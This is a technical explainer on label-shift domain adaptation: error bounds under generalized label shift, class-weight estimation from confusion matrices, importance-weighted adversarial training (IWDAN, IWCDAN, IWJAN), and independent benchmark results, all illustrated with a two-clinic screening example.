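A trained encoder will rarely satisfy GLS exactly. Tachet des Combes and colleagues measure how far the predictions depart from it with the conditional error gap, written Δ here. For each true class and each wrong prediction, the probability that a member of the class receives that prediction may differ between source and target, and Δ is the largest such difference. With two classes, Δ is the larger of the differences in false alarm rate and miss rate. Under GLS, Δ is zero.

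Their error decomposition theorem holds for any classifier, whether or not GLS does:

|ε_S − ε_T| ≤ L1(Y) · (worst-class error) + 2(k − 1) · Δ,

where L1(Y) is the L1 distance between the source and target class frequencies and k is the number of classes.

To prove it, let a_ij be the probability that a source member of class j receives the wrong prediction i, and let b_ij be the same probability in the target. Adding up the errors over all pairs with i ≠ j, and then adding and subtracting q_j · a_ij, gives

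ε_S − ε_T = Σ (p_j · a_ij − q_j · b_ij) = Σ (p_j − q_j) · a_ij + Σ q_j · (a_ij − b_ij).

In the sum that contains p_j − q_j, the a_ij for wrong predictions i add up to e_j. That sum is therefore at most Σ |p_j − q_j| · e_j, which is at most L1(Y) times the worst-class error. In the sum that contains a_ij − b_ij, each difference is at most Δ, each class has k − 1 wrong predictions, and the frequencies q_j add up to one, so the sum is at most (k − 1) · Δ.

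The theorem is true with k − 1 in place of 2(k − 1). The published proof works with a mixture of source and target prediction rates and replaces both mixing weights with 1 in the Δ term. It then sets one of the weights to zero elsewhere, and doing the same in the Δ term would have removed half of that term.

For the screening classifier under GLS, Δ is zero and L1(Y) is 0.4, so the error rates at the two clinics can differ by at most 0.4 × 20% = 8 points. The actual difference is 3 points. In the table, the share of diseased patients at the second clinic varies, while the class error rates stay at 5% and 20%.

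| Diseased at second clinic | Target error | Sum of errors (limit 40%) | Error gap | Limit on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.5% | 19% | 6 points | 16 points |
| 30% | 9.5% | 22% | 3 points | 8 points |
| 50% | 12.5% | 25% | 0 points | 0 points |
| 90% | 18.5% | 31% | 6 points | 16 points |

The gap is always three eighths of the limit because the limit doesn't account for a cancellation. When one class becomes more frequent, others become less frequent by the same total amount, so only the differences between the class error rates matter. The theorem remains true if the limit is changed from L1(Y) times the worst-class error to the total variation between the class frequencies times the difference between the highest and lowest class error rates. For the clinics, the new limit is 0.2 × 15 = 3 points, which equals the actual gap.

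Under GLS, the target error is at most the worst-class error, which is 20% here. The original bound can be less useful than that, since it limits the second clinic's error to 12.5% + 8 points = 20.5%. It does better when the shift is smaller. With 40% diseased at the second clinic, the limit would be 16.5%.

Suppose GLS fails because the second clinic's scanner makes the disease harder to see, and the classifier misses 30% of diseased patients there instead of 20%. The target error is 0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 30% = 12.5%, exactly the source error. Δ is 10 points, so the published theorem's bound on the gap is 8 + 2 × 10 = 28 points, but the actual gap is zero. The second clinic has fewer diseased patients, which offsets the higher miss rate, so equal overall errors are not evidence that GLS holds.

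### How much the bounds tell a user

The bound depends heavily on the number of classes. Office-Home has 65, so the theorem multiplies Δ by 128. If even one type of misclassification is one point more common in the target than in the source, the bound exceeds 100% and is uninformative. Even with equal class frequencies, Δ would have to be under 0.08 points to guarantee a gap below 10 points.

The bound can be very loose even with ten classes. In the subsampled digits test, a network trained with DANN classified 26% of MNIST's 3s as 5s. If it rarely made that mistake on USPS, Δ was about 26 points, and the Δ term alone allowed a gap of about 470 points between source and target error. The target error was 13.3%.

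The bound includes the factor k − 1 because small differences could add up. For example, members of a class might receive each of the 64 wrong predictions one percentage point more often in the target. But the overall error doesn't depend on which wrong prediction an example receives. The sum with a_ij − b_ij equals Σ q_j · (e_j − f_j), where f_j is the error rate of class j in the target. So the largest difference between a class's source and target error rates can replace the whole Δ term, with no factor that grows with the number of classes.

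This version is also more informative about what aligning features can achieve. The classifier misclassifies examples of a class when their features fall in a certain region of feature space, and the probability of any region differs between two distributions by at most their total variation. If the source and target feature distributions of every class were within 0.01 in total variation, no class's error rate could differ between domains by more than one percentage point. In the same situation, the published theorem would allow a difference of 128 points for Office-Home.

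A user without target labels can measure only one of the three quantities in the bound, the worst-class error, using labelled source data held out from training. This estimate is noisy when there are many classes. If each of 65 classes had a true error rate of 10% and 60 held-out images, the highest measured rate would typically be about 20%. L1(Y) depends on the unknown target class frequencies, which the user can estimate from unlabelled target data if GLS holds.

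Estimating Δ requires many target labels. With 65 classes, Δ is the largest of 4,160 differences. Office-Home has about 15,500 images in four collections, or roughly 60 per class in each. One more misclassified image therefore changes a measured rate by 1.7 percentage points, and can change the Δ term by more than 200 points.

Tachet des Combes and colleagues nevertheless see an advantage over earlier upper bounds, such as the one behind DANN, because those depend on the unknown best labelling functions in feature space. Their own bound does not avoid this problem, since Δ, like the constant β in Ganin and colleagues' theorem, changes with the encoder and requires target labels. Δ is still easier to estimate than β, because it describes the classifier in use and a labelled target sample is enough. Estimating β also requires a search for the classifier with the lowest combined error.

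Training cannot reduce Δ directly either, because aligning the features class by class requires target labels. Tachet des Combes and colleagues therefore align the weighted source marginal with the target marginal. GLS implies that these marginals match, but a match guarantees GLS only under further conditions.

Both bounds also hold under a weaker condition than GLS. Their proofs use the features only through the rates at which each class receives each prediction, so it is enough for these rates to be the same in both domains. Suppose the encoder gives each patient a score and the classifier flags scores above 0.5. At the first clinic, diseased patients' scores are spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.9. At the second clinic, 20% of them score between 0.4 and 0.5 and the rest between 0.5 and 0.6. Healthy patients' scores have the same distribution at both. GLS does not hold, but the classifier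 misses 20% of diseased patients at both clinics, so Δ is zero and both bounds hold as if GLS were true.

The difference shows up when the classifier changes. The second clinic has fewer diseased patients, so its staff might raise the threshold to 0.6 to avoid false alarms. That classifier would miss 40% of diseased patients at the first clinic and all of them at the second. GLS would have ruled this out, because it guarantees equal prediction rates for every classifier on Z. Conversely, if every classifier on Z had equal prediction rates, GLS would hold, since any region of feature space can be the region where some classifier predicts a given class.

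For a fixed classifier, equal prediction rates amount to GLS for the prediction Ŷ, which is a very coarse representation of the input. With equal rates, the classifier flags 27.5% of patients at the second clinic if 30% of them are diseased, and 42.5% if half are. The staff can observe this frequency without diagnosing any patients.

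## Estimating class weights from the classifier's own predictions

The second clinic's staff can use that frequency to work out the share x of their patients who are diseased. If GLS holds, the classifier flags 5% of the healthy patients and 80% of the diseased ones, or 5% + 75% · x of all patients. A flagged frequency of 27.5% therefore means that x is 30%, which again gives class weights of 1.4 for healthy and 0.6 for disease.

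### The equations for any number of classes

Lipton and colleagues derived the general form for a fixed classifier under label shift, and Tachet des Combes and colleagues showed that it also holds under GLS. Let μ_i be the share of target inputs that the classifier assigns to class i. Let C be the confusion matrix, whose entry C_ij is the share of source examples with predicted class i and true class j.

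1. Under GLS, a member of class j receives prediction i with the same probability a_ij in both populations.
2. Adding up over the true classes gives μ_i = Σ a_ij · q_j, where q_j is the frequency of class j in the target.
3. The target frequency q_j is w_j · p_j, the class weight times the source frequency, and a_ij · p_j is C_ij. So μ_i = Σ C_ij · w_j, or μ = Cw in matrix form.

If C has an inverse, w = C⁻¹μ. Labelled source data give C, and unlabelled target data give μ. For the clinics, C is

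| | Healthy | Diseased |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted healthy | 0.475 | 0.10 |
| Predicted diseased | 0.025 | 0.40 |

and the second clinic's predictions split 72.5% to 27.5%, so the equations are

0.475 · w_healthy + 0.10 · w_disease = 0.725

0.025 · w_healthy + 0.40 · w_disease = 0.275

Their solution is 1.4 and 0.6. After submitting their paper, Lipton and colleagues learned that a 1966 epidemiology article on comparing a screening test with a reference test had anticipated the estimator.

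The classifier can be inaccurate, since the equations account for its errors, but C must have an inverse. It has none if the classifier gives every example the same prediction. Lipton and colleagues describe the typical invertible case as one where the classifier predicts each class more often for its own members than for members of any other class. With four or more classes, this does not guarantee an inverse. Suppose a classifier gets half of each of the classes K, L, M and N right. It splits its errors on K and L evenly between M and N, and its errors on M and N evenly between K and L. It then assigns a quarter of the examples to each class whether the population is half K and half L or half M and half N, so C has no inverse. C always has an inverse if the classifier gets more than half of every class right.

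### Why direct inversion is unstable

In practice C and μ are estimated from samples, and inverting C can magnify their sampling errors. Suppose a much worse classifier flags 45% of healthy patients and 50% of diseased ones. If the prevalence x at the second clinic is 30%, then under GLS the classifier flags 45% + 5% · x = 46.5% of the patients there. An error of one point in this frequency changes the estimate of x by 20 points. With 400 patients, the frequency has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so the estimated prevalence has a standard error of about 50 points.

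Errors in C can do even more harm. If a small source sample happened to show equal flag rates for healthy and diseased patients, the estimated matrix would have no inverse. When the rates are nearly equal, the estimated weights can be arbitrarily wrong, as Azizzadenesheli, Yang and colleagues (2019) point out in *Regularized Learning for Domain Adaptation under Label Shifts*.

The smallest singular value of C, σ, measures the danger. It is the smallest factor by which C can shrink a vector, and it is about 0.37 for the good classifier and 0.025 for the bad one. Lipton and colleagues prove that, with high probability,

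‖ŵ − w‖² ≤ (constant / σ²) · (‖w‖² · log n / n + k · log m / m),

where ŵ is the estimate, n the number of labelled source examples and m the number of target inputs. The theorem requires n to exceed 80 · log n / σ², which is about 5,100 patients even for the good classifier. For a perfect classifier, σ is the frequency of the rarest class. With 65 equally common classes, the requirement would be over 5 million labelled images, more than 300 times the size of Office-Home. The requirement is surely stricter than necessary, but rare classes do make the estimate worse, however good the classifier.

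Lipton and colleagues compute C on source data held out from the classifier's training. If σ falls below a threshold, they set all the weights to one. They also set negative weights to zero, because a negative weight would reward the classifier for its errors on that class.

### The quadratic programme

Tachet des Combes and colleagues avoid the inverse and look for the admissible weights that fit the equations best:

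minimise ½ · ‖μ̂ − Ĉw‖², subject to w_j ≥ 0 for every class j and Σ w_j · p_j = 1.

The hats mark estimates from samples. Since w_j · p_j is the implied target frequency of class j, the constraints require the frequencies to be nonnegative and add up to one.

Suppose the bad classifier flags only 43% of the second clinic's patients. Inversion then gives a prevalence of −40%, with weights of 2.8 for healthy patients and −0.8 for sick ones. Replacing the negative weight with zero leaves the healthy weight at 2.8, which implies that 140% of the patients are healthy. The quadratic programme gives weights of 2 and 0, which imply that all of the patients are healthy.

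The programme limits the damage but does not remove the instability. An exact solution always satisfies the sum constraint, because the entries of Ĉw sum to Σ w_j · p_j and the entries of μ̂ sum to one. If it also has no negative weights, the programme returns it unchanged. So if the bad classifier flags 49% of patients, inversion and the programme both estimate the prevalence at 80%.

C and μ change whenever the encoder or the classifier does, so Tachet des Combes and colleagues re-estimate the weights in each epoch, or pass through the data. All weights start at one.

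1. With each batch, the algorithm adds the classifier's probabilities for every source example to the column of Ĉ for its true class. It adds the probabilities for the target examples to μ̂.
2. At the end of the epoch, it divides both totals by the number of examples and solves the quadratic programme.
3. The new weights are half the programme's solution plus half the old weights. The totals go back to zero.

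If the programme returned 0.6 for disease after every epoch, the weight would move from 1 to 0.8, 0.7 and 0.65. Tachet des Combes and colleagues found that this moving average worked better than using each solution directly. They used a factor of 0.5 in all their experiments and suggest that tuning it could help. On the small Office collections, they updated the weights only every 15 epochs so that each estimate would use more data. The extra computation is negligible. Training on Office-Home requires solving a problem with 65 unknowns about 100 times, compared with tens of thousands of gradient steps.

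The derivation also works with predicted probabilities in place of predicted classes, because both depend only on Z. If GLS held at every step, μ = Cw would hold at every step with the same w, so it would also hold for μ and C averaged over steps, even though the network changes.

A weakness is that the source predictions are made on the network's training examples, where it usually does better than on new ones. If the network had memorised the first clinic's patients, Ĉ would show no errors, and the estimated prevalence at the second clinic would equal the flagged frequency, 27.5% instead of 30%.

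### When GLS is false

The equations correct only for errors that the classifier also makes on the source. Suppose the second clinic's scanner makes the disease harder to see, so that the classifier misses 40% of diseased patients instead of 20%. The classifier then flags 0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 60% = 21.5% of the patients. With 0.785 and 0.215 on the right-hand side, the equations give weights of 1.56 and 0.44, which imply a prevalence of 22% instead of the true 30%.

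The staff cannot detect the error from these numbers. The weights are positive, the implied frequencies sum to one, and Cw equals μ exactly. A clinic with the old scanner and a prevalence of 22% would produce the same predictions. The staff would get a warning only if the classifier flagged fewer than 5% or more than 80% of patients, because one of the weights would then be negative.

Lipton and colleagues suggest a check that uses more than the predictions. For each function in a family of functions of the features, it compares the average over the weighted source examples with the average over the target. If label shift holds, the two averages should differ by no more than sampling error. For a fixed network, this might reveal the new scanner. Adversarial training weakens the check because it changes the encoder until the two distributions look alike.

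### Weights measured on digits

Tachet des Combes and colleagues compared estimated and true weights on the subsampled transfer from USPS to MNIST. They applied the equations to four networks. The first had no adaptation, and the second used DANN. The third used IWDAN, a version of DANN that applies the estimated weights during training, and the fourth used IWDAN with the true weights instead.

| Digit | True weight | No adaptation | DANN | IWDAN | Trained with true weights |
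|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.19 | 1.14 | 1.06 | 1.19 | 1.19 |
| 1 | 1.61 | 1.40 | 1.15 | 1.61 | 1.60 |
| 2 | 1.96 | 2.42 | 1.66 | 1.92 | 2.01 |
| 3 | 2.24 | 1.49 | 1.33 | 1.96 | 2.14 |
| 4 | 2.16 | 4.21 | 1.95 | 2.31 | 2.10 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| 6 | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| 7 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.62 | 1.02 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 9 | 0.66 | 0.29 | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.66 |
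| Distance from true weights | 0 | 2.31 | 1.15 | 0.38 | 0.12 |

The distance is Euclidean, the square root of the summed squared errors. Setting every weight to one would give a distance of 2.16, so the estimates from the unadapted network were worse than assuming no shift. Most of the estimates' error comes from the digit 4. The network labelled 38% of MNIST's 9s and 24% of its 6s as 4, and solving the equations attributed the surplus to real 4s.

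DANN's estimates are too close to one for most digits, which fits its objective of giving both populations the same feature marginal. During training, its estimates moved closer to the true weights and then away again, while IWDAN's moved steadily closer.

IWDAN's network had its worst results on the digit 7. It estimated that class's weight as 0.55 instead of 0.70, classified 82.1% of 7s correctly and labelled 11.2% of them as 9, whose weight it overestimated. It also underestimated the weight of 3, its next-worst digit, and classified 87.7% of 3s correctly. Training with the true weights raised the share of correct 7s to 92.7% and cut the confusion with 9 to 1.9%, which suggests that the wrong weights helped cause the errors.

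A likely mechanism is that a low weight for 7 and a high one for 9 leave the weighted source marginal with too few 7s and too many 9s. To match it, the encoder has to give some of MNIST's 7s the features of 9s. The classifier then predicts 7 less often, which keeps the estimated weight low. If the classifier makes no source errors and the marginals match exactly under wrong weights, the equations return those same weights.

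The estimated weight for a digit can be wrong even when the network classifies that digit accurately. The weight for 4 was off by as much as the weight for 7, but the network got 96.9% of 4s right. The weight for 4 was too high, probably because the network also labelled some 6s, 7s and 9s as 4.

Tachet des Combes and colleagues caution that GLS may not hold at any point during training and that they do not fully understand how the weights evolve. In practice, a user also could not obtain the distance of 0.12, because they would not have the true weights to train with.

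### Regularised and newer estimators

Azizzadenesheli and colleagues estimate the departure from no shift, θ = w − 1, and penalise large departures. They minimise

‖Ĉθ − b̂‖ + Δ_C · ‖θ‖, where b̂ is μ̂ minus the predicted class frequencies in the source

and Δ_C is an upper bound on the sampling error in Ĉ. They do not square the norm in the penalty, because a squared penalty could shrink large shifts too much. The weights are then 1 + λθ̂, where θ̂ is the estimate and λ is between 0 and 1. Their error bound still contains 1/σ, but it holds for any sample size, and its target term lacks the factor √k in Lipton and colleagues' bound.

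In their theoretical analysis, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues set λ to one if the number of target inputs is at least 1 / (θ_max² · (σ − 1/√n)²), ignoring logarithmic factors, and to zero otherwise. θ_max is the largest shift the user wants to guard against. With 10,000 labelled patients and θ_max equal to the true shift between the clinics, λ becomes one at about 25 unlabelled patients for the good classifier and about 14,000 for the bad one. In experiments on digits and small photographs, they report that partially applying the weights improved accuracy by at least 10% when target data were scarce.

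Several estimators from 2025 and 2026 start from a trained classifier. In *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026) first count the predicted classes of the target examples on which the classifier is most confident. They then go through the remaining examples from most to least confident, multiplying each one's class probabilities by the current class-weight estimates and adding the most likely class to the count. The initial count covers a share of examples equal to the classifier's lowest accuracy on any class, which is 80% for the screening classifier. Zhang and colleagues argue that almost all of these initial predictions are correct, but their supporting result shows only that overall accuracy stays at or above 80% under label shift, and the errors could be among the confident predictions. They report better estimates on MNIST and CIFAR-10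 than the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm, which had beaten confusion-matrix methods in earlier work when the probabilities were well calibrated.

Lee, Ma and Zhao (2025), in *Efficient Inference under Label Shift in Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, also cover numerical labels, such as a measure of lung function, for which no finite confusion matrix exists. They start with a guess at the ratio of target to source label densities, use it to get a consistent estimate of the ratio, and then use that estimate to get one with the smallest possible variance in a broad class of estimators. The method involves solving an integral equation and requires a model that predicts functions of the label from the input.

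*Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* (2025) estimates the class frequencies online and uses them to reweight a pre-trained classifier's output. *Semiparametric Learning from Open-Set Label Shift Data* (2025) gives estimates and confidence intervals for class proportions when the target contains a class that the source lacks. The confusion-matrix equations don't account for such a class. If 10% of the second clinic's patients had a new disease that the classifier always flagged, and 27% had the old one, the equations would give a prevalence of about 40% for the old one.

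These estimators all assume label shift, which for learned features means GLS, so none is guaranteed to estimate prevalence correctly at a clinic whose scanner hides the disease.

These estimators differ in how easily they could be rerun as the features change. Both the quadratic programme and the regularised regression need only Ĉ and μ̂, which training produces anyway, so either can run after every epoch. Tachet des Combes and colleagues ran the programme this way, while Azizzadenesheli and colleagues designed the regression for a given classifier and a separate part of the source data. The regression also pulls the weights towards one, which would be a drawback in adversarial training, where weights of one turn the method back into DANN. Zhang and colleagues' procedure is fast enough to repeat, but it assumes an accurate classifier, and a network is not accurate early in training. Lee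 and colleagues' method would need a new prediction model each time the encoder changed, so it suits fixed features.

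## Importance-weighted adversarial training and its measured results

DANN trains the encoder to make the source and target feature marginals equal, which forces errors when class frequencies differ between the domains. Training can instead match the target marginal to the source marginal weighted by estimated class weights. Tachet des Combes and colleagues built three methods on this idea in 2020, and the idea has since had one large independent test.

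### What GLS implies about the marginals

Let p_j and q_j be the frequencies of class j in the source and the target. Under GLS, the target marginal is

q(z) = Σ q_j · q(z | j) = Σ w_j · p_j · p(z | j).

The first equality splits the target by class. The second uses the definition of the class weight, q_j = w_j · p_j, and GLS, q(z | j) = p(z | j). The sum on the right is the weighted source marginal, written p^w(z) below.

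Suppose Z records only whether an X-ray shows an opacity, and that at both clinics 80% of diseased patients and 5% of healthy patients have an opacity. Opacities then appear in 42.5% of patients at the first clinic and 27.5% at the second. At the first clinic, healthy patients with an opacity make up 2.5% of all patients, and diseased patients with an opacity make up 40%. Weighting these groups by 1.4 and 0.6 gives 3.5% + 24% = 27.5%, which matches the second clinic.

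The same holds for the product of features and predictions that CDAN's discriminator receives, because anything computed from Z also has the same distribution within each class.

This equality is necessary but not sufficient for GLS. A discriminator can test the equality with unlabelled target data once the weights are known.

### The training loop

All three methods use the same algorithm.

1. Set every class weight to one.
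2. Draw a batch of labelled source inputs and an equally large batch of unlabelled target inputs.
3. Update the discriminator to lower a weighted adversarial loss, the encoder to raise that loss, and the encoder and classifier together to lower a weighted classification loss.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the epoch's batches run out. Then re-estimate the weights with the quadratic programme and moving average described earlier, and start the next epoch.

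In the first epoch all the weights are one, so the adversarial loss is the same as DANN's. If the quadratic programme returned the true weights for the clinics every time, the weighted source would be 60:40 in the second epoch and 65:35 in the third, compared with 70:30 in the target. The total variation form of the lower bound also applies to the weighted source, so an exact match would force a combined error of at least 10% in the second epoch and 5% in the third. On the Office collections, the weights change only every 15 epochs, so the encoder trains on DANN's objective for the first 15.

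### What the weighted discriminator measures

The weighted adversarial loss multiplies each source term by the weight of the example's class y:

L_DA^w = − average over source of w_y · log d(g(x)) − average over target of log(1 − d(g(x)))

Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove that its minimum over all discriminators measures the distance between p^w and q.

1. Group the terms by feature value. Source examples of class j with features z have probability p_j · p(z | j) and weight w_j. Adding them up over the classes gives p^w(z), so z contributes −p^w(z) · log d(z) − q(z) · log(1 − d(z)) to the loss.
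2. Choose the best d(z) separately for each z. Setting the derivative to zero gives d(z) = p^w(z) / (p^w(z) + q(z)).
3. Put this value back and add up over z. The result is ln 4 − 2 · JS(p^w, q), where JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence.

As in DANN, raising this loss lowers the divergence, now between p^w and q, and a trained discriminator only approximates the best one.

An encoder that outputs only each patient's correct label does not reach DANN's optimum, because the labels split 50:50 at the first clinic and 70:30 at the second. Weighting the first clinic's two classes by 1.4 and 0.6 makes the split 70:30 in both populations. Even the best discriminator can then only guess which clinic a patient came from, so no change to the encoder can raise its loss further.

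The proof requires p^w to be a probability distribution, so Σ w_j · p_j must equal one. Initial weights of one satisfy this constraint, the quadratic programme enforces it, and averaging preserves it. Inverting the confusion matrix and replacing negative weights with zero can violate it, and then no encoder can match the weighted source to the target.

Weighted discriminators are older than this algorithm. *Importance Weighted Adversarial Nets for Partial Domain Adaptation* (2018) addresses targets that lack some source classes. It uses one discriminator to compute a weight for each source example and another to compare the weighted source with the target, and it includes the same argument about the Jensen-Shannon divergence. But its weights depend on the features, and weights of q(z) / p(z) would match the marginals for any encoder whose source features cover the target's. Class weights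 allow much less freedom because they are only k numbers with one constraint. Li and colleagues had already used class weights in adversarial training with several source populations.

### IWDAN, IWCDAN and IWJAN

IWDAN, the importance-weighted domain adversarial network, is DANN with this loss. IWCDAN gives the discriminator the product of features and predictions, as CDAN does, and applies the same class weights.

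IWJAN modifies the joint adaptation network (JAN) of Mingsheng Long and others, which replaces the discriminator's prediction with the maximum mean discrepancy. JAN measures the similarity of pairs of examples with a function called a kernel, and training adjusts the kernel to make the populations look as different as possible. The squared discrepancy is the average similarity within the source, plus the average similarity within the target, minus twice the average similarity between the two. IWJAN multiplies each pair's similarity by the class weight of every source example in the pair. A pair of one healthy and one diseased patient from the first clinic counts 1.4 × 0.6 = 0.84 times, and a pair of healthy patients, one from each clinic, counts 1.4 times.

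### The classification loss and the worst class

The classifier's loss also has weights, but they don't depend on the target:

L_C^w = average over source examples of −log(probability of the correct class) / (k · p_y)

Dividing by p_y makes every class contribute equally. In the August pneumonia data, where 0.1% of patients are ill, each ill patient gets a weight of 500 and each healthy patient a weight of about 0.5.

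Tachet des Combes and colleagues justify this loss by their bounds, but the loss averages over the classes, while the bounds contain the worst-class error. A classifier that gets every healthy patient right and misses 20% of diseased ones has a class-averaged error of 10%, and the bound on its joint error is 40%. A classifier that is wrong about 11% of each class has an average error of 11% and a bound of 22%. The first classifier is therefore better by average error but worse by the bound. The gap between average and worst-class error can be large when there are many classes. With 65 classes, an average error of 1% is compatible with a 65% error on one class. To follow the theory, training would have to give extra weight to whichever class currently has the highest error.

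Making every class contribute equally to the source loss matches the target only if the target's classes are equally common. Under GLS, weighting each source example by w_y would make the expected source loss equal the expected target loss.

The published formulas are also inconsistent. The main text gives the loss above for all three methods, but the appendix multiplies it by w_y for IWJAN. If the source classes are equally common, the appendix version is the same as weighting by w_y. If 0.1% of source patients and 5% of target patients were ill, the appendix version would give ill patients about 50 times the total weight of healthy ones, even though few target patients are ill.

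### The experiments of 2020

Tachet des Combes and colleagues added the weights to the public code for DANN, CDAN and JAN and kept the original settings without tuning them. For IWDAN and IWCDAN, they used a small convolutional network on digits and ResNet-50 on the larger images. Each result is an average over five runs.

The main test of the theory used 100 tasks from MNIST to USPS. Each task kept a random fraction of each digit, between 0.1 and 1, in either the source or the target, using 50 random lists of ten fractions. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between the class frequencies ranged from 0.006 to 0.095, after some draws were discarded by hand to spread the values evenly. IWDAN was more accurate than DANN on all 100 tasks, with a mean gain of 6.55 points. IWCDAN beat CDAN on 94, with a mean gain of 2.25 points. The gains grew with the divergence, as the lower bound suggests. With the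 true weights instead of estimated ones, the mean gains were 8.14 and 2.81 points. All 100 tasks use the same two image collections, so they are good evidence about the effect of the shift's size but weak evidence about other kinds of data.

On the original versions of four benchmarks, IWDAN improved on DANN by 1.2 to 2.7 points, and IWCDAN improved on CDAN by 0.1 to 1.1 points. The gains were much larger when the source contained only 30% of the images from the first half of its classes. The table gives target accuracy (%) on these subsampled tasks, with no digits results for JAN.

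| Method | Digits | VisDA | Office-31 | Office-Home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 75.7 | 49.0 | 75.7 | 51.3 |
| DANN | 83.2 | 52.9 | 76.2 | 51.8 |
| IWDAN | 92.5 | 60.2 | 82.6 | 57.6 |
| IWDAN, true weights | 94.5 | 62.1 | 84.4 | 60.9 |
| CDAN | 88.2 | 60.2 | 81.6 | 56.3 |
| IWCDAN | 93.2 | 65.8 | 83.9 | 61.2 |
| IWCDAN, true weights | 94.8 | 66.9 | 85.5 | 63.7 |
| JAN | – | 50.6 | 78.2 | 53.9 |
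| IWJAN | – | 57.1 | 82.6 | 55.9 |
| IWJAN, true weights | – | 61.3 | 86.2 | 57.4 |

IWDAN's gains over DANN range from 5.8 to 9.3 points. (The paper's text gives the smallest gain as 5.6, but its table implies 5.8.) The digits average combines a gain of 12.7 points from MNIST to USPS, where subsampling raises the divergence to 0.065, and a gain of 5.9 points from USPS to MNIST, where the divergence is 0.028.

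IWCDAN usually gained less than IWDAN because CDAN already encourages GLS without importance weights. If the predictions are right and the class frequencies are equal, fooling CDAN's discriminator requires the features to match within each class, which is GLS. Tachet des Combes and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation for the small gains on the original benchmarks.

Using the true weights instead of estimated ones improves IWDAN by 1.8 to 3.3 points on the subsampled tasks. The largest difference is on Office-Home, where IWDAN has to estimate 65 weights from few images. On the original digits, IWCDAN does no better with the true weights than with the estimated ones.

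An ablation on the subsampled digits separated the two weighted losses, using the true weights.

| Weighted loss | Added to DANN | Added to CDAN |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 83.2 | 88.2 |
| Classification only | 84.5 | 91.0 |
| Adversarial only | 94.4 | 93.2 |
| Both | 94.5 | 94.8 |

For DANN, weighting the adversarial loss accounts for nearly all of the improvement, which supports the diagnosis that matching the wrong marginals caused the errors. For CDAN, both losses help. A second ablation with estimated weights had the same pattern, with slightly lower scores for the adversarial loss. The score for DANN with only the classification loss changed from 84.5 to 84.2, although the published formula for that loss contains no class weights. The difference may be variation between runs, or the code may have used weights that the formula omits.

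### How far to trust these numbers

Every accuracy above is the best test accuracy at any epoch, and a user without target labels could not tell which epoch that was. This selection rule understates IWDAN's advantage over DANN, because training for a fixed number of epochs would have hurt DANN more than IWDAN, whose accuracy kept rising on the subsampled digits.

The rule is a bigger problem when differences are small. The USPS test set has 2,007 images, so an accuracy of about 93% has a standard error of roughly 0.6 points, and taking the maximum over many epochs tends to select one whose accuracy is high by chance. IWCDAN's gain of 0.2 points on the original digits could easily be noise. The five runs all use the same test images, so averaging over them doesn't remove this error. IWJAN's average gain on the original Office-31 was also 0.2 points, and it did worse than JAN in every run on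 two of the six tasks.

The experiments also omit a simple baseline that trains on the source alone and multiplies the classifier's output probabilities by the estimated class weights. On subsampled Office-31 and Office-Home, DANN beat plain source training by only half a point. Much of IWDAN's gain there therefore comes from undoing harm that adversarial training causes. IWDAN still beat plain training by more than 6 points on both datasets, but the paper doesn't show how much of that gain correcting the outputs alone would achieve.

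### An independent test

*RLSbench* (Garg, Erickson and colleagues, 2023) provides that comparison. Lipton and Smola, who worked on the confusion-matrix estimator, are co-authors, but nobody from the IWDAN paper is.

They took 14 datasets of images, text and tables, including tumour images from different hospitals, and formed 56 source-target pairs. They redrew only the target's class frequencies, at random, at five levels of severity from no added shift to severe, with two draws per level. They trained more than 30,000 models on the resulting 560 pairs. Within each class, the data differ between source and target as they do in the original datasets, except in the pairs where the target is a held-out part of the source. They chose the settings and the stopping epoch by accuracy on held-out source data, without target labels.

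Besides 13 existing methods, they tested two corrections that work with almost any of them.

- **Resampling** balances the classes in the source. In each epoch, it also resamples the target so that the classifier's predicted classes are equally common.
- **Reweighting** comes after training. It estimates the target's class frequencies with the regularised regression of Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, multiplies each predicted probability by the estimated frequency of its class, and rescales the results to add up to one.

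Suppose a classifier trained on balanced classes gives a patient a 60% probability of disease. At the second clinic, 30% of patients have the disease. Multiplying each class's predicted probability by its share of patients there gives 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 for disease and 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 for healthy. The corrected probability of disease is 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.28) ≈ 39%, so the prediction changes to healthy.

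The table gives accuracy averaged over all levels of shift. The image column is the mean of 11 datasets. The other columns are Retiring Adults (predicting income from survey data), MIMIC (predicting hospital readmission) and CivilComments (detecting toxic comments). "Both corrections" means resampling and reweighting.

| Method | Images | Income | Readmission | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 68.9 | 77.4 | 57.6 | 86.8 |
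| Plain training, reweighted | 69.0 | 80.0 | 59.0 | 89.1 |
| DANN | 70.9 | 77.2 | 56.4 | 86.6 |
| IWDAN | 70.8 | 77.4 | 56.5 | 87.0 |
| DANN, both corrections | 71.8 | 79.4 | 59.2 | 88.8 |
| CDAN | 71.4 | 78.1 | 56.7 | 86.9 |
| IWCDAN | 71.5 | 78.4 | 56.7 | 87.2 |
| CDAN, both corrections | 72.3 | 80.4 | 59.9 | 88.9 |

Weighting the alignment changed average accuracy by at most a third of a point in any column, though these averages include mild shifts, where there is little to correct. Under severe shifts, Garg and colleagues report that IWDAN and IWCDAN improved on DANN and CDAN, but by much less than the two corrections did, and often fell below plain training.

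The 2020 paper did not compare IWCDAN with plain training with reweighted outputs, which beat it by 1.6 to 2.3 points on the text and tabular datasets. (Balancing the source made no difference to plain training, since most of the sources were already balanced.) On images, IWCDAN was ahead on average, 71.5 to 69.0. Most of that lead comes from VisDA, where the change is from rendered to real images and IWCDAN scored 72.8 to reweighted plain training's 52.1. Without VisDA, the average lead would be 0.8 points. IWCDAN was also 6 to 8 points ahead on Office-Home, DomainNet (photographs to paintings, sketches and clip art) and the tumour images, but it was 9 points behind on satellite images from later years and 1 to 3 points behind on three other datasets.

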